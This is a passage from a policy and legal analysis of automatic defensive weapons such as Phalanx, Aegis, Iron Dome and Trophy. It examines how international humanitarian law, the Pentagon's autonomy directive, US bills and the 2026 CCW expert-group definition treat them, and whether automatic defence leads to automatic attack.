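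An officer who authorises automatic interception has the same duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as one who orders an air strike, although these are usually much easier to meet when intercepting. Kleczkowska calls the legality of automatic interceptors "indisputable" because they respond to an attack under way. That is a good argument about a state's right to defend itself, but it doesn't establish that a particular shot complies with IHL. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves.

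The law also limits the argument from speed, because the shortage of time has to come from the attack and not from the defender's choice of weapon. According to the ICRC, choosing a fast autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a slower system could stop the same threat and leave somebody time to intervene, the commander may have to use it.

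### Five grounds for accepting automatic fire

People who accept automatic defence usually justify it by some combination of five reasons: nobody has time to approve the shot, the target is a munition, the attack is already under way, the weapon covers a limited area, and people nearby can switch it off. All five can apply to a missile approaching a ship over empty water, so that case doesn't help much in deciding which of them matter.

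Lack of time explains why a navy wants automatic fire, but it doesn't justify the shot. A soldier who meets a stranger in a dark street may also have no time to decide, and that doesn't make the stranger an enemy. Automatic fire can also be justified when there is time for a human decision. A tank crew with ten seconds' warning of a guided missile could approve the interception, but their approval would add little.

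Targeting munitions is a stronger reason to call a weapon defensive, because a machine that destroys a missile is not choosing a person to kill. The ICRC would allow a wider range of targets. It wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", including tanks, warships and fighter jets, which usually have people inside. It would also set strict rules on where and when the weapons can be used and how they are supervised.

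Allowing a weapon to fire only when an attack is under way prevents a machine from starting the fighting, which matters most in peacetime. During a war, an enemy missile is already a lawful target while it sits on a lorry, so waiting for the launch is usually a matter of policy, not law.

If a weapon covers only a bounded area, the person who switches it on can find out who else might be there. The ICRC notes that ships' anti-missile systems generally operate in controlled environments. But the boundary also has to keep other people out of danger, which it would not do if an automatic gun covered a market square.

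An operator can't use an off switch in time to prevent a mistake that takes half a second, but can use it to prevent the next one. The switch is needed if the system stays on longer than the judgement to activate it is likely to remain sound.

No single ground is enough to justify automatic fire. The combination that comes closest is a target that is a munition and an area clear of other people, provided somebody keeps watching for changes. When both conditions hold, automatic fire would be acceptable even if the crew had a minute to spare, because a human check would protect hardly anyone. However, the first condition assumes that the computer has correctly identified the object as a munition, and none of the other four grounds guarantees that.

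### Six hard cases

The table tests the grounds on six harder cases, with the missile over empty sea for comparison.

| Case | No time to approve | Target is a munition | Attack under way | Bounded place, clear of others | Person can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship on empty sea | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Air-defence battery firing at a crewed aircraft | Sometimes | No | Not always | Depends on air traffic | Yes |
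| Interception over a city | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Automatic return fire at a mortar crew | Partly | No | Usually | No | Yes, but far from the target |
| Border sentry gun | Rarely | No | Rarely | Bounded, but people may enter | If somebody is on duty |
| Interception over the launching country | Often | Probably | Probably | No | Yes, but perhaps not after firing |
| Interceptor drone that can strike the ground | Varies | Only in its air-defence role | Varies | Only if it stays within its limits | Only while its radio link works |

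A crewed jet that flies at 250 metres per second and appears on radar 100 km away takes more than six minutes to arrive, so the weapon's crew usually has time to approve the shot. The case for automatic fire is stronger if many aircraft arrive together or fly in low. An enemy pilot is a lawful target, but the aircraft may be friendly or civilian, and a mistake would kill the people aboard. A human should normally have to approve fire against crewed aircraft, even though the weapon's purpose is defensive.

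When a weapon defends a city, its target is a munition, but debris from the interception can fall on people. Suppose a rocket that lands in a populated area kills two people on average, and the debris from an interception kills 0.1. Intercepting then kills fewer people on average if the rocket has more than a 5 per cent chance of landing in a populated area. Iron Dome's map of defended areas reflects a comparison of this kind, made in advance. The ICRC's proposal to allow autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent would, if taken literally, rule out automatic defence of a city. That seems the wrong result when nobody has time to approve the interception and letting the rocket land would probably kill more people.

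Suppose a mortar crew fires from 5 km away, the defender's radar needs ten seconds to locate the mortar, and shells take 32 seconds to travel in either direction. The defender's shell lands ten seconds after the crew's first shell, so it can only prevent later ones. If the crew fires every five seconds, a 20-second wait for approval allows about four more shells. That is a serious drawback, but the crew may have set up beside a school, and during the wait they may leave or try to surrender. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly. The prohibition would have to address an army's possible argument that it was aiming at the mortar, which is military by nature, and not at the crew.

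A person walking at 1.5 metres per second takes more than three minutes to cross a 300-metre strip covered by a sentry gun, which leaves plenty of time for a guard to look. Crossing a border is not in itself an attack, and the person could be a farmer or a refugee. The ICRC warns that a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender may look, to a sensor, much like one preparing to fire.

The ICRC also regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A 1996 agreement required fencing, monitoring and other precautions for mines, but most states decided that this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines the following year. Similar precautions may not be enough for sentry guns either.

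Kleczkowska cites the lawyer Yoram Dinstein's view that an attack is complete once someone presses the launch button, which makes the missile's impact "a mere technicality". On this view, a state may destroy the missile while it is still over the country that launched it. But soon after launch, the defender may not know where the missile is going or whether it is a weapon, since rockets also launch satellites. A damaged missile could also drop its warhead on a third country. A defender therefore has good reason to wait if it can intercept the missile later. If it can't, it should at least have decided beforehand which launches to treat as attacks.

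An interceptor drone that rams other drones might also be able to dive on a lorry. Its designers may have meant it for defence, but a software change could give it new targets. Sari (2026) expects machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and environments. A rule for each engagement would work better than labelling the drone defensive. For example, the drone could attack other drones automatically above a certain height and inside a set area, but need a person's approval to strike anything on the ground. Outsiders would find it hard to check that the software followed this rule.

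### Inbound munitions or defensive purpose

A rule that allows automatic fire only at inbound munitions would cover the city's interceptors, but not the sentry gun or the return fire at the mortar crew. A rule that allows automatic fire for defensive purposes could cover all three, because each can protect people from attack.

The purpose rule can also count attacks on missile launchers as defensive. CEPA's *Iron Dome Shows AI’s Risks and Rewards*, an article from a Washington think tank, describes Israel's approach to missile defence as including such attacks as well as interception. Bombing a launcher may protect a town as effectively as intercepting the rockets, but it can kill the launcher's crew and anyone nearby. If "defensive" covers anything that reduces a threat, it covers almost all military action.

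The munition rule is stricter about targets but applies regardless of why the sides are fighting. It would let an invading army use Trophy on its tanks and automatic interceptors to protect its bombers. This is consistent with IHL, which generally applies the same combat rules to both sides, though some people will object. A rule that depended on which side was in the right would also achieve little, since both governments would claim to be.

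The munition rule is hard to apply to drones. HPCR defines missiles as unmanned, self-propelled weapons that are guided or ballistic, and has a separate category for unmanned aircraft that carry and launch weapons. A drone that explodes on its target fits the first definition, and one that drops a bomb and returns fits the second. The defender may not know which kind it is facing. A rule for all unmanned objects would avoid this problem, but it would also cover unarmed drones and depend just as heavily on correct identification.

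Anugrah (2024), in *A Defense for Guardian Robots*, proposes separate legal rules for defensive autonomous weapons, which would aim only at other weapons. Anugrah admits that "defence" has no agreed definition and that states could abuse the term, and suggests that a treaty list the characteristics of a defensive weapon and require the response to match the scale of the attack. The requirement to aim only at weapons is the most important part of this proposal, because matching the scale would do little without it. An army that returned one shell for each it received would match the scale of the attack and could still kill the mortar crew.

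### Saving lives and the misidentified airliner

The moral argument for automatic interception is that destroying a missile wrongs nobody, while letting it arrive may kill people. If only a machine can stop it in time, requiring human approval puts those people at risk without protecting anyone else. Wesley and Poynton similarly say in Small Wars Journal that defending a ship from missiles is not morally identical to searching a city for individuals.

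Richemond-Barak and Feinberg add that interception can save lives on both sides, because a government whose towns are safe is under less pressure to bomb launch sites. By their figures, there was one Palestinian civilian casualty for every 1.8 rockets in the Gaza war of 2008–09, before Iron Dome, and one for every 3.5 in the war of 2014. But total casualties rose from 376 to 1,283, because the second war involved far more rockets. They accept that interception may encourage an enemy to fire more. If it does, casualties per rocket can fall while total casualties rise, so these figures are weak evidence that Iron Dome saved Palestinian lives. The case that it saved lives in Israeli towns is much stronger.

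The argument fails if the object is an airliner. Its passengers have done nothing to lose their protection, and destroying it saves nobody. The moral rule is "destroy missiles", but the machine can only destroy what it has classified as a missile, so any justification for using it must also cover its mistakes.

Anugrah replies that defensive systems pose a danger only in extreme malfunctions, and that nearly all of Iron Dome's failures have been missed interceptions. That may be true of a short-range system that fires at rockets, but it is weak evidence about systems that operate where aircraft are flying. In most of the wrongful shootings described earlier, the defenders thought they were firing at a missile.

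A supporter of automatic defence can accept some risk of error and still argue that it saves more lives than it takes. Whether it does depends partly on how often the ship is attacked, even when the weapon and its defensive purpose stay the same. Suppose automatic fire raises a ship's chance of stopping a missile by 20 percentage points, and a missile that gets through kills 30 sailors. Suppose also that each day in automatic mode carries a one in 1,000 chance of shooting down an airliner with 150 people aboard. If a missile comes every ten days on average, automatic fire saves an average of 0.6 lives a day and takes 0.15. If one comes every 100 days, it saves only 0.06 and still takes 0.15.

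Even where the total favours automatic fire, it moves some of the danger from sailors, who know they are in a war, to passengers who never agreed to take part. The navy therefore owes those passengers more than a favourable average, and HPCR's rule for cases of doubt gives some idea of what. A commander may attack an object that normally serves civilian purposes only if all the information reasonably available gives reasonable grounds to believe that it has become, and remains, a military objective. In automatic mode, the commander has to meet that standard before the track appears, for every object that could match the criteria. A commander who switched the system on without obtainable local flight schedules or a civilian radar feed would find it hard to claim to have met it.

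## How laws and treaty drafts treat defensive systems

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. IHL applies to them as it does to other weapons, and the other written rules on automatic defence are mostly national policies, bills and drafts. Some of the exceptions these texts make for defence only remove an extra layer of official approval and do not give permission to let a machine fire.

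### The Pentagon's exception

The best-known policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and requires approval at the same level again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals.

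The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review, including supervised systems that select and engage equipment "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The system must be protecting a base with people in it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard. Either a shortage of time or a large number of attackers is enough. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode meets these conditions when it fires at a missile, and so does Trophy when it stops a rocket.

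The directive defines a "supervised" system as one whose operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. This is a weaker requirement than the word suggests. A sailor who can shut down a gun after a wrongful burst may count as supervising it, even if nobody could have stopped that burst.

The exemption also covers more than incoming munitions. A crewed fighter is equipment too, so a battery that fires automatically at jets could qualify if the attack left little time or involved many aircraft. A human check is most valuable for this kind of target, because the jet may be friendly.

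### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a similar but narrower exemption. The table applies both versions to four invented cases.

| Case | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic gun on a crewed ship, firing at missiles | Exempt | Exempt |
| Automatic launcher some distance from the base it protects | Unclear | Exempt |
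| Automatic gun protecting an uncrewed boat from drones | Needs senior review | Exempt |
| Automatic gun that selects swimmers as targets | Needs senior review | Needs senior review |

The second case is unclear under the 2012 version because it refers to "local defense" and does not mention networks. The 2023 version explicitly allows a weapon to stand apart from the base and receive its information over a network. This suits modern air defence, but it also makes the exemption depend on links that can fail. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was supposed to be part of a network but was cut off from most of it.

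The larger change in the 2023 version is the third case, which exempts supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment, even if the attack is neither time-critical nor large. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this makes it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

The usual argument for automatic defence is weak for an uncrewed boat, because a missile that sinks it kills no crew. In the earlier model of expected harm, the harm from a missed attacker is mostly financial, so a much smaller risk of killing somebody by mistake is enough to make holding fire the better default. The case for protecting the boat would be stronger if it carried the radar that warns a crewed ship, but the exemption applies whether or not it does.

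The 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon by the absence of further intervention by a "human operator", and the 2023 version refers only to an "operator". This change is less significant than it looks because the new text still defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out.

The 2023 version also adds a requirement that officials document why a weapon falls within an exemption, once before development and once before fielding. This should make it harder for a service to call a weapon defensive without explaining why, although outsiders cannot check the explanation unless the Pentagon releases it. Human Rights Watch wants the reviews themselves to be transparent and waivers to be rare.

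President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026. The 2023 version still appears to be in force, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

### What an exempt weapon must still do

The exemption removes only the senior review. An exempt weapon still needs approval through the ordinary procurement process and realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. Its design must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises or operates it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The 2012 version required the services to carry out legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with no exception for defensive ones. It also let the deputy secretary of defence waive most of the senior review's requirements in an emergency, but not the legal review.

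A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt an operator for more input. An officer who authorises automatic fire to the east for five minutes should therefore be able to rely on the system not to fire to the north, or in the sixth minute. This makes advance authorisation safer, because the officer doesn't have to remember to switch the system off.

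The directive also requires displays that clearly show what the operator must do and what the system will do by itself. The Patriot setup used in April 2003 would have had trouble meeting that standard, because making a launcher ready could either prepare it to fire or cause it to fire.

Jamming is exempt from senior review under a separate provision for weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities at all. It therefore applies to a gun shooting at a rocket but would not apply to an automatic counter-attack on a foreign computer, even though the counter-attack might do more harm to bystanders. Other policies may restrict such a counter-attack.

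A weapon's exemption from senior review does not give a commander a defence if a shot is unlawful. Even if the navy was right to buy a gun without that review, a captain whose gun shot down an airliner would still have to explain what precautions the ship took that day.

### Two proposals in Congress

Congress could make rules that the Pentagon can't change by itself. H.R. 9729, a House bill from July 2026, would exempt missile defence and systems that engage incoming weapons. This exemption is stronger than the directive's because it would free those systems from the bill's own restrictions, not just from an additional review. American forces would still have to comply with IHL.

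The two parts of that exemption may not cover the same shots, because "missile defence" describes a type of system, while engaging an incoming weapon is a particular use of one. Patriot is a missile-defence system that can also shoot at aircraft. If the exemption applies to the system, it would cover Patriot even when the target is a piloted jet. If it applies to the engagement, a crew would lose the exemption when they switched from missiles to aircraft. The second reading would be the better rule, although it would not have helped the Tornado, which the computer had classified as a missile.

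A Senate committee's text for the annual defence bill would require supervision of autonomous weapons and a means of intervening. If being able to stop the whole operation is enough, an ordinary off switch might do, and crews could go on using Phalanx and Trophy much as they do now. That requirement could apply to every autonomous weapon, but it would add little to what the directive already demands of supervised systems. If a person must be able to stop each shot, Trophy could not comply at close range, where the rocket arrives in half a second, so the requirement would need an exception for such systems.

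Neither proposal binds anyone unless Congress passes it and the president signs it.

### How the UN expert group defined an autonomous weapon

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its expert group had to draft elements of a possible agreement without deciding the agreement's legal form. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the group met for ten days in 2026, in March and in the week that ended on 4 September.

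GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon could still meet this description if somebody had set its target parameters beforehand. The description would therefore have covered Aegis in Auto-Special, since the crew's doctrine statements are such parameters. But the draft left room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", which could have meant missile defences.

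The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 contains a revised definition, which the lawyer Aurel Sari quotes in an article for the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The definition covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results without an operator intervening.

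Before the adoption, the group's chair said that whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, not on its primary function or the purpose engineers designed it for. This account comes from an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function, from states the chair didn't name, but had not adopted them.

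The difference matters for weapons with more than one use. Engineers designed Phalanx to stop missiles, so a test of primary function might have excluded it. But it counts as an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25, because in automatic mode it can also fire at a helicopter with people aboard. The same reasoning applies to Aegis and Patriot.

A literal reading of the reference to loss of life might still exclude a few defences. A system that could destroy only rockets, and whose debris could never hurt anyone, would not be capable of a lethal engagement. Few real systems are that harmless, and even Trophy could kill a soldier standing nearby. A government could argue, though, that such an engagement was not lethal under the text because the soldier was not the target.

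### Picking a group or describing a class

The chair also distinguished between the people planning or carrying out an attack choosing a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, and giving the machine a category and letting it find the members. A weapon that finds its own targets within a category still falls within the definition.

This resembles the earlier distinction between approving a list of drones and approving an area. An operator who marks 12 drones has determined the group, so the engagement may fall outside the definition. If the operator instead authorises fire at anything that meets set criteria, as crews do with automatic missile defences, the computer determines which objects belong to the class, and the definition covers the system.

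The chair's example suggests that a person can mark a whole formation without examining each member. The definition could therefore exclude group approval from the rules for autonomous weapons, even if the operator has barely looked at the individual tracks.

### Weapons spread over a network

Sari calls the definition a mixed success and is mainly concerned about how it treats networks. Earlier drafts required a system's parts to be "functionally integrated", while the final version covers weapons and components merely "operating together". The chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. A launcher is integral to a missile battery, whereas a distant radar might send a track to that battery today and to a different one tomorrow.

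Air defence increasingly works in that way. If a ship fires automatically at a missile using another ship's radar, it is hard to say whether the autonomous weapon is the firing ship alone or both ships together. Sari notes that the combination may change with the circumstances, so it may not be possible to identify it in advance. States might then have to review the legality of sensors that are not themselves weapons, and it is unclear whether the group intended that.

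A broad review helps identify the causes of misidentification, because the errors often begin outside the weapon. A review of the Patriot launcher alone would have missed the Tornado's faulty IFF and the battery's missing communications equipment.

### Why inclusion is not prohibition

A weapon that meets the definition is not automatically illegal. On 3 September the Swiss delegate described the text as having two tiers, prohibiting certain systems and regulating others, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

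The December draft has two tiers. The first would prohibit inherently indiscriminate weapons, and the use of any autonomous weapon when people can't anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires. The second would allow the remaining weapons under conditions. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that a person can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.

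An Aegis crew already does most of this. Its doctrine statements limit targets by speed, height and direction, and the key limits how long automatic fire lasts. A cap on the number of engagements would be less welcome, because a ship that reached it during a saturation attack would need someone to renew the authorisation while more missiles were on the way. The crew could set the cap high enough to avoid that, but a very high cap would do little to restrict the system.

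The December draft would also allow the defence of a city. It would confine weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians, but unlike the ICRC's proposal, it would not require civilians to be absent.

The September report doesn't create a new prohibition. The French delegate reminded the group that the text is not a treaty, and the Portuguese delegate said the group was not developing new law. The chair removed a paragraph because its use of "shall" sounded like treaty language to some delegations. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which it said had dealt with manufacturing.

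Governments that wanted their missile defences left out of the definition have therefore lost little so far, but they could lose more if a binding treaty adopts it. Every later restriction on autonomous weapons could then apply to missile defence unless the negotiators write an exception. Excluding defensive weapons from the start would also have been risky, because a state could later have given them new targets.

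### Türkiye and self-protection

Türkiye supported the report but recorded its own interpretation. It said that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within limits a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". It also said that the text's references to control and human judgement do not require constant, direct human control over every phase of a weapon's use.

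This concern probably comes from a measure in the December draft that asked states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. If read too strictly, the measure might prohibit an aircraft from changing course to avoid a missile or from jamming the radar that guides it. Türkiye's reading would allow both if a person had authorised them before take-off.

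That is advance authorisation, which seems reasonable for dodging or jamming, but "self-protection" could also include shooting. An uncrewed aircraft that fires at a ground radar to protect itself may kill the radar's crew, even though nobody aboard the aircraft was in danger. Türkiye did not say whether its reading covers shooting. The Pentagon's 2023 exemption for systems that protect uncrewed vehicles raises the same question.

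The statement is also one government's interpretation, not the whole group's, even though the chair agreed to put it on the record. Türkiye added that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I and that the group's work should not lead to a legally binding instrument. Türkiye reads "must" in the report as reflecting only obligations that a state already has.

### Limiting targets or agreeing exceptions

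The ICRC would regulate defensive systems without creating a special category for them. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urges states to keep the definition in paragraph 25 and add two rules. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Earlier drafts included a similar restriction, and the ICRC objected to its removal.

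The restriction exists because some objects are military only for a time. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon reaches it. A missile's status does not change like this. The restriction therefore addresses the danger that an advance authorisation will go out of date because the target's status has changed.

Campaigners have focused on getting a binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. By the middle of the November conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The two figures measure slightly different things, and neither shows how many governments would exempt missile defence.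 The campaign accepted in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome appeared to be within the bounds of meaningful human control, so a government can support a treaty without opposing automatic interception.

The table compares three possible tests. A purpose test would exempt defensive weapons from the rules, paragraph 25 defines which weapons are under discussion, and the ICRC's limits specify what those weapons may target.

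| Weapon in automatic mode | Would a purpose test leave it out? | Does paragraph 25 cover it? | Would the ICRC's target limits allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun firing at missiles | Yes | Yes, if it can also kill | Yes |
| Battery firing at crewed warplanes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Return fire at a mortar crew | Arguably | Yes | Disputed |
| Border gun firing at people | Arguably | Yes | No |
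| Drone searching for tanks | No | Yes | Yes |

As the last row shows, the ICRC's target limits treat an attack drone searching for tanks the same as a gun defending against missiles, because tanks and missiles are both military by nature. The ICRC relies on its other limits, such as those on area, duration and supervision, to distinguish the two cases. These other limits matter most for the tank crew, who might be trying to surrender.

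Amoroso and Tamburrini, who proposed the "if-then" rules described earlier, would require a high level of human control by default and permit less only in exceptions that states have agreed on, so a government could not exempt its own weapon just by calling it defensive. States could, for instance, exempt automatic fire at incoming shells but not border guns.

A list of exceptions has a clear advantage over a general exemption for defence, because negotiators would have to state exactly which engagements it covers. They could attach conditions, such as a closed airspace or a time limit. But a list also goes out of date. An exception for "missiles" might leave crews unsure about attack drones, and an exception for "drones" might allow automatic fire at a civilian camera drone. States would need a way to revise the list, and any one of them could block a revision in a forum that requires consensus.

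### The November 2026 conference

The group sent its report to the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on binding rules. On 21 November, states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

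Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. A diplomat who took part said the military powers had imposed many obstacles but that a protocol "remains a possibility". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could take a more pessimistic view.

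The exclusion of defensive systems could come up again before 2028. Türkiye noted that paragraph 25 leaves room for future understandings, and Sari expects the unresolved questions about the definition to return. Because the CCW works by consensus, a single state could hold up an agreement that lacks an exemption for missile defence or one whose exemption it considers too broad.

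## Whether automatic defence leads to automatic attack

Exempting missile defence is a bigger step if automatic fire is likely to spread from interception to attack. It could spread in four ways:

- An armed force gives defensive hardware an attacking role.
- Officials reuse the argument from speed to justify weapons that attack.
- Governments stretch the word "defensive" until it covers enemy launchers and their crews.
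- Militaries get used to people having a smaller role and stop expecting a larger one.

### New roles and wider definitions

Some defensive hardware already has a second role. Ships' close-in guns can fire at small boats, and Bode and Watts quote Russia's state arms exporter, which advertises an upgraded gun for use against "open enemy manpower and firing points on the shore". But filters like those on Phalanx select fast objects that could hit the ship, so they would screen out a soldier on a beach. Somebody would have to aim the gun at the shore, or write new software for it to attack the shore automatically.

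Russia has also fired S-300 air-defence missiles at Ukrainian cities, but people chose the coordinates beforehand. In both cases the hardware was used to attack, but the automation was not. An interceptor drone that recognises targets through a camera may be different, because a software update could enable it to recognise lorries.

Some evidence suggests that the meaning of "defensive" can widen. The Pentagon's 2023 directive, for example, extended the exemption from senior review to systems that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment. A missile launcher is equipment, so a navy might argue that an uncrewed boat was defending itself when it fired automatically at a launcher on the coast, even though the launcher's crew would be in as much danger as in any other attack.

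### The argument from speed, applied to attack

The argument for automatic defence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An incoming weapon will do serious harm unless the defender stops it within seconds.
2. A person can't make an informed decision in that time.
3. A machine can respond in time and is accurate enough.
4. The defender should therefore let the machine fire.

One can turn this into an argument for automatic attack by changing only the first premise, to the claim that a target will escape unless the attacker strikes within seconds.

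American officials have appealed to speed without distinguishing defence against incoming missiles from attack. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North American airspace, who told senators in 2020 that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. He said this would allow decisions at "the speed of relevance" while people kept the decisions that ethics required them to make. In 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

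The argument for automatic defence, that a person cannot decide in time, does not hold for most attacks. Attackers usually choose when to strike, and a bridge or a fuel depot will still be there after an officer has spent a day checking it. Being ten seconds late is also less serious for an attacker, who usually loses one chance to hit a target, than for a defender, who may lose the ship.

An attacker can often use the weapon's flight time to reconsider the attack. A missile that flies 100 km at 250 metres per second takes 400 seconds to arrive. If it has a working radio link, an officer can launch it, spend a minute checking the target while it flies, and call off the attack if necessary. The check does not delay the missile. In the earlier example of a ship under attack, the interceptor met the missile after less than 20 seconds, which leaves much less time to reconsider.

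### Fleeting targets and air-defence radars

The argument is stronger for targets that soon move or hide. Suppose a mobile missile launcher leaves at a random moment, after an average of τ seconds, and an officer takes c seconds to check it. The chance of losing the target during the check is 1 − e^(−c/τ). A one-minute check would lose about 5 per cent of launchers that stay for 20 minutes on average, and 39 per cent of those that stay for two minutes on average.

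Letting 39 per cent of the launchers escape is serious, since any of them may fire at a city the next day. But the check may also save people. If one in ten of the vehicles that the computer picks out is a civilian lorry, and the officer spots most of these mistakes, many commanders would accept the loss. They could also let fewer launchers escape by keeping armed drones near where launchers are likely to appear, which shortens the flight and leaves more of the two minutes for the check.

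Attacks on air defences are harder still. A radar crew may transmit for half a minute, then switch off and drive away. The radar may also be guiding a missile toward the attacking aircraft. At 800 metres per second, a missile fired from 40 km away arrives in 50 seconds. If the aircraft fires back with a missile of the same speed, it will reach the radar too late to stop the incoming one. However, the radar's crew may switch off when they see it coming. The longer the pilot waits to fire, the less likely this is to save the aircraft.

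In missile defence, the enemy creates the time pressure. The same is true when an enemy radar is guiding a missile toward an aircraft, which gives some support to automatic return fire at the radar, although people operate it. This reasoning doesn't support sending a weapon to patrol for hours and attack any radar that switches on.

### The step that Wesley and Poynton take

Wesley and Poynton's article in Small Wars Journal shows how the argument for missile defence can turn into an argument for attack. They start from the exemption for missile defence in H.R. 9729, the House bill on autonomous weapons, which rests on the premise that a person can't approve every shot. "Once that principle is accepted, the debate becomes contextual", they write. For them, the question is then which missions need real-time approval and which a commander can authorise beforehand. Their main example of a mission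 that can be authorised beforehand is the hour-long attack on armoured vehicles described earlier.

Exempting defence against missiles means that approval of each shot is not an absolute rule, but it justifies another exemption only if the same grounds apply. They mostly don't apply to tanks. An armoured column moving at 10 metres per second takes more than eight minutes to cross 5 km. The vehicles also have people inside, who may not be attacking anyone.

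Wesley and Poynton have other arguments for autonomy against armour. They think that a machine may identify vehicles more accurately than a tired soldier, that future swarms may outpace the chain of command, and that enemies may not accept the limits America sets for itself. None of these arguments depends on the precedent of missile defence, which mainly makes the proposal sound less new than it is.

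### Harpy and anti-ship missiles

Several weapons already carry out attacks with little or no human involvement after launch. They support the worry that automatic missile defence leads to automatic attack, but only if speed is the reason they are autonomous.

The best-known is Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, says that the last human decision is to launch it, which is not a judgement about a particular target. The manufacturer's promotional material said that Harpy loiters for many hours and attacks radars autonomously, but in 2015 the company's communications office told Saxon that a person is always in the loop when the system acquires a target, and that current systems have no loitering mode.

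If the promotional material is accurate, the long patrol explains the drone's autonomy better than speed does. A radar might switch on at any point during the patrol, far from the operator. The drone must turn toward it quickly, but at 50 metres per second it needs 100 seconds to cover 5 km. An operator with a radio link could call off the attack in that time. Without a link, the decision to launch must remain valid for the whole patrol. If something unexpected happens in the area every ten hours on average, the earlier formula for outdated authorisations gives about a 45 per cent chance of it happening during a six-hour patrol.

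Anti-ship missiles search for their own targets mainly because they are fired from long range. Whoever fires one may have had hours to plan the attack. By the horizon formula, a ship with a radar 20 metres up can detect another ship's 20-metre superstructure only within about 37 km. A missile fired from 120 km away and travelling at 300 metres per second flies for 400 seconds, and a target moving at 15 metres per second can travel 6 km in that time. The missile therefore has to search about 110 square kilometres with its own seeker, and it may find the wrong ship. In 1982 two Argentine Exocets meant for British warships hit the container ship Atlantic Conveyor and killed 12 people.

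The newer American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile can recognise its target with less outside help. DARPA, which started the programme, wanted a missile that depended less on data links and satellite navigation, both of which an enemy can jam. Better data links can reduce autonomy, however. Saxon notes that later versions of the older Harpoon missile let a person control the final attack.

Historically, some autonomy in attack came before automatic defensive guns, and was one of the reasons for building them. Bode and Watts trace Phalanx to the alarm after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with missiles in 1967. Those missiles already used their own radars to home in on a ship.

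### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the pressure for autonomy comes largely from jamming. An operator usually flies an attack drone by watching its video, and a jammer near the target can cut the link in the last few hundred metres. With newer guidance software, the operator marks a target on the screen and the drone completes the attack alone. An analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment told 24 Kanal (2026), a Ukrainian broadcaster, that drones can now finish a mission after Russian jamming cuts the link. A person still chooses the target, so this resembles firing a homing missile.

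On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, Ukrainian officials who examined the wreckage found a small Nvidia computer where the antenna would normally be. The drone could look for a type of target, probably propane tanks in this case, and attack it. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall before it reached the petrol station.

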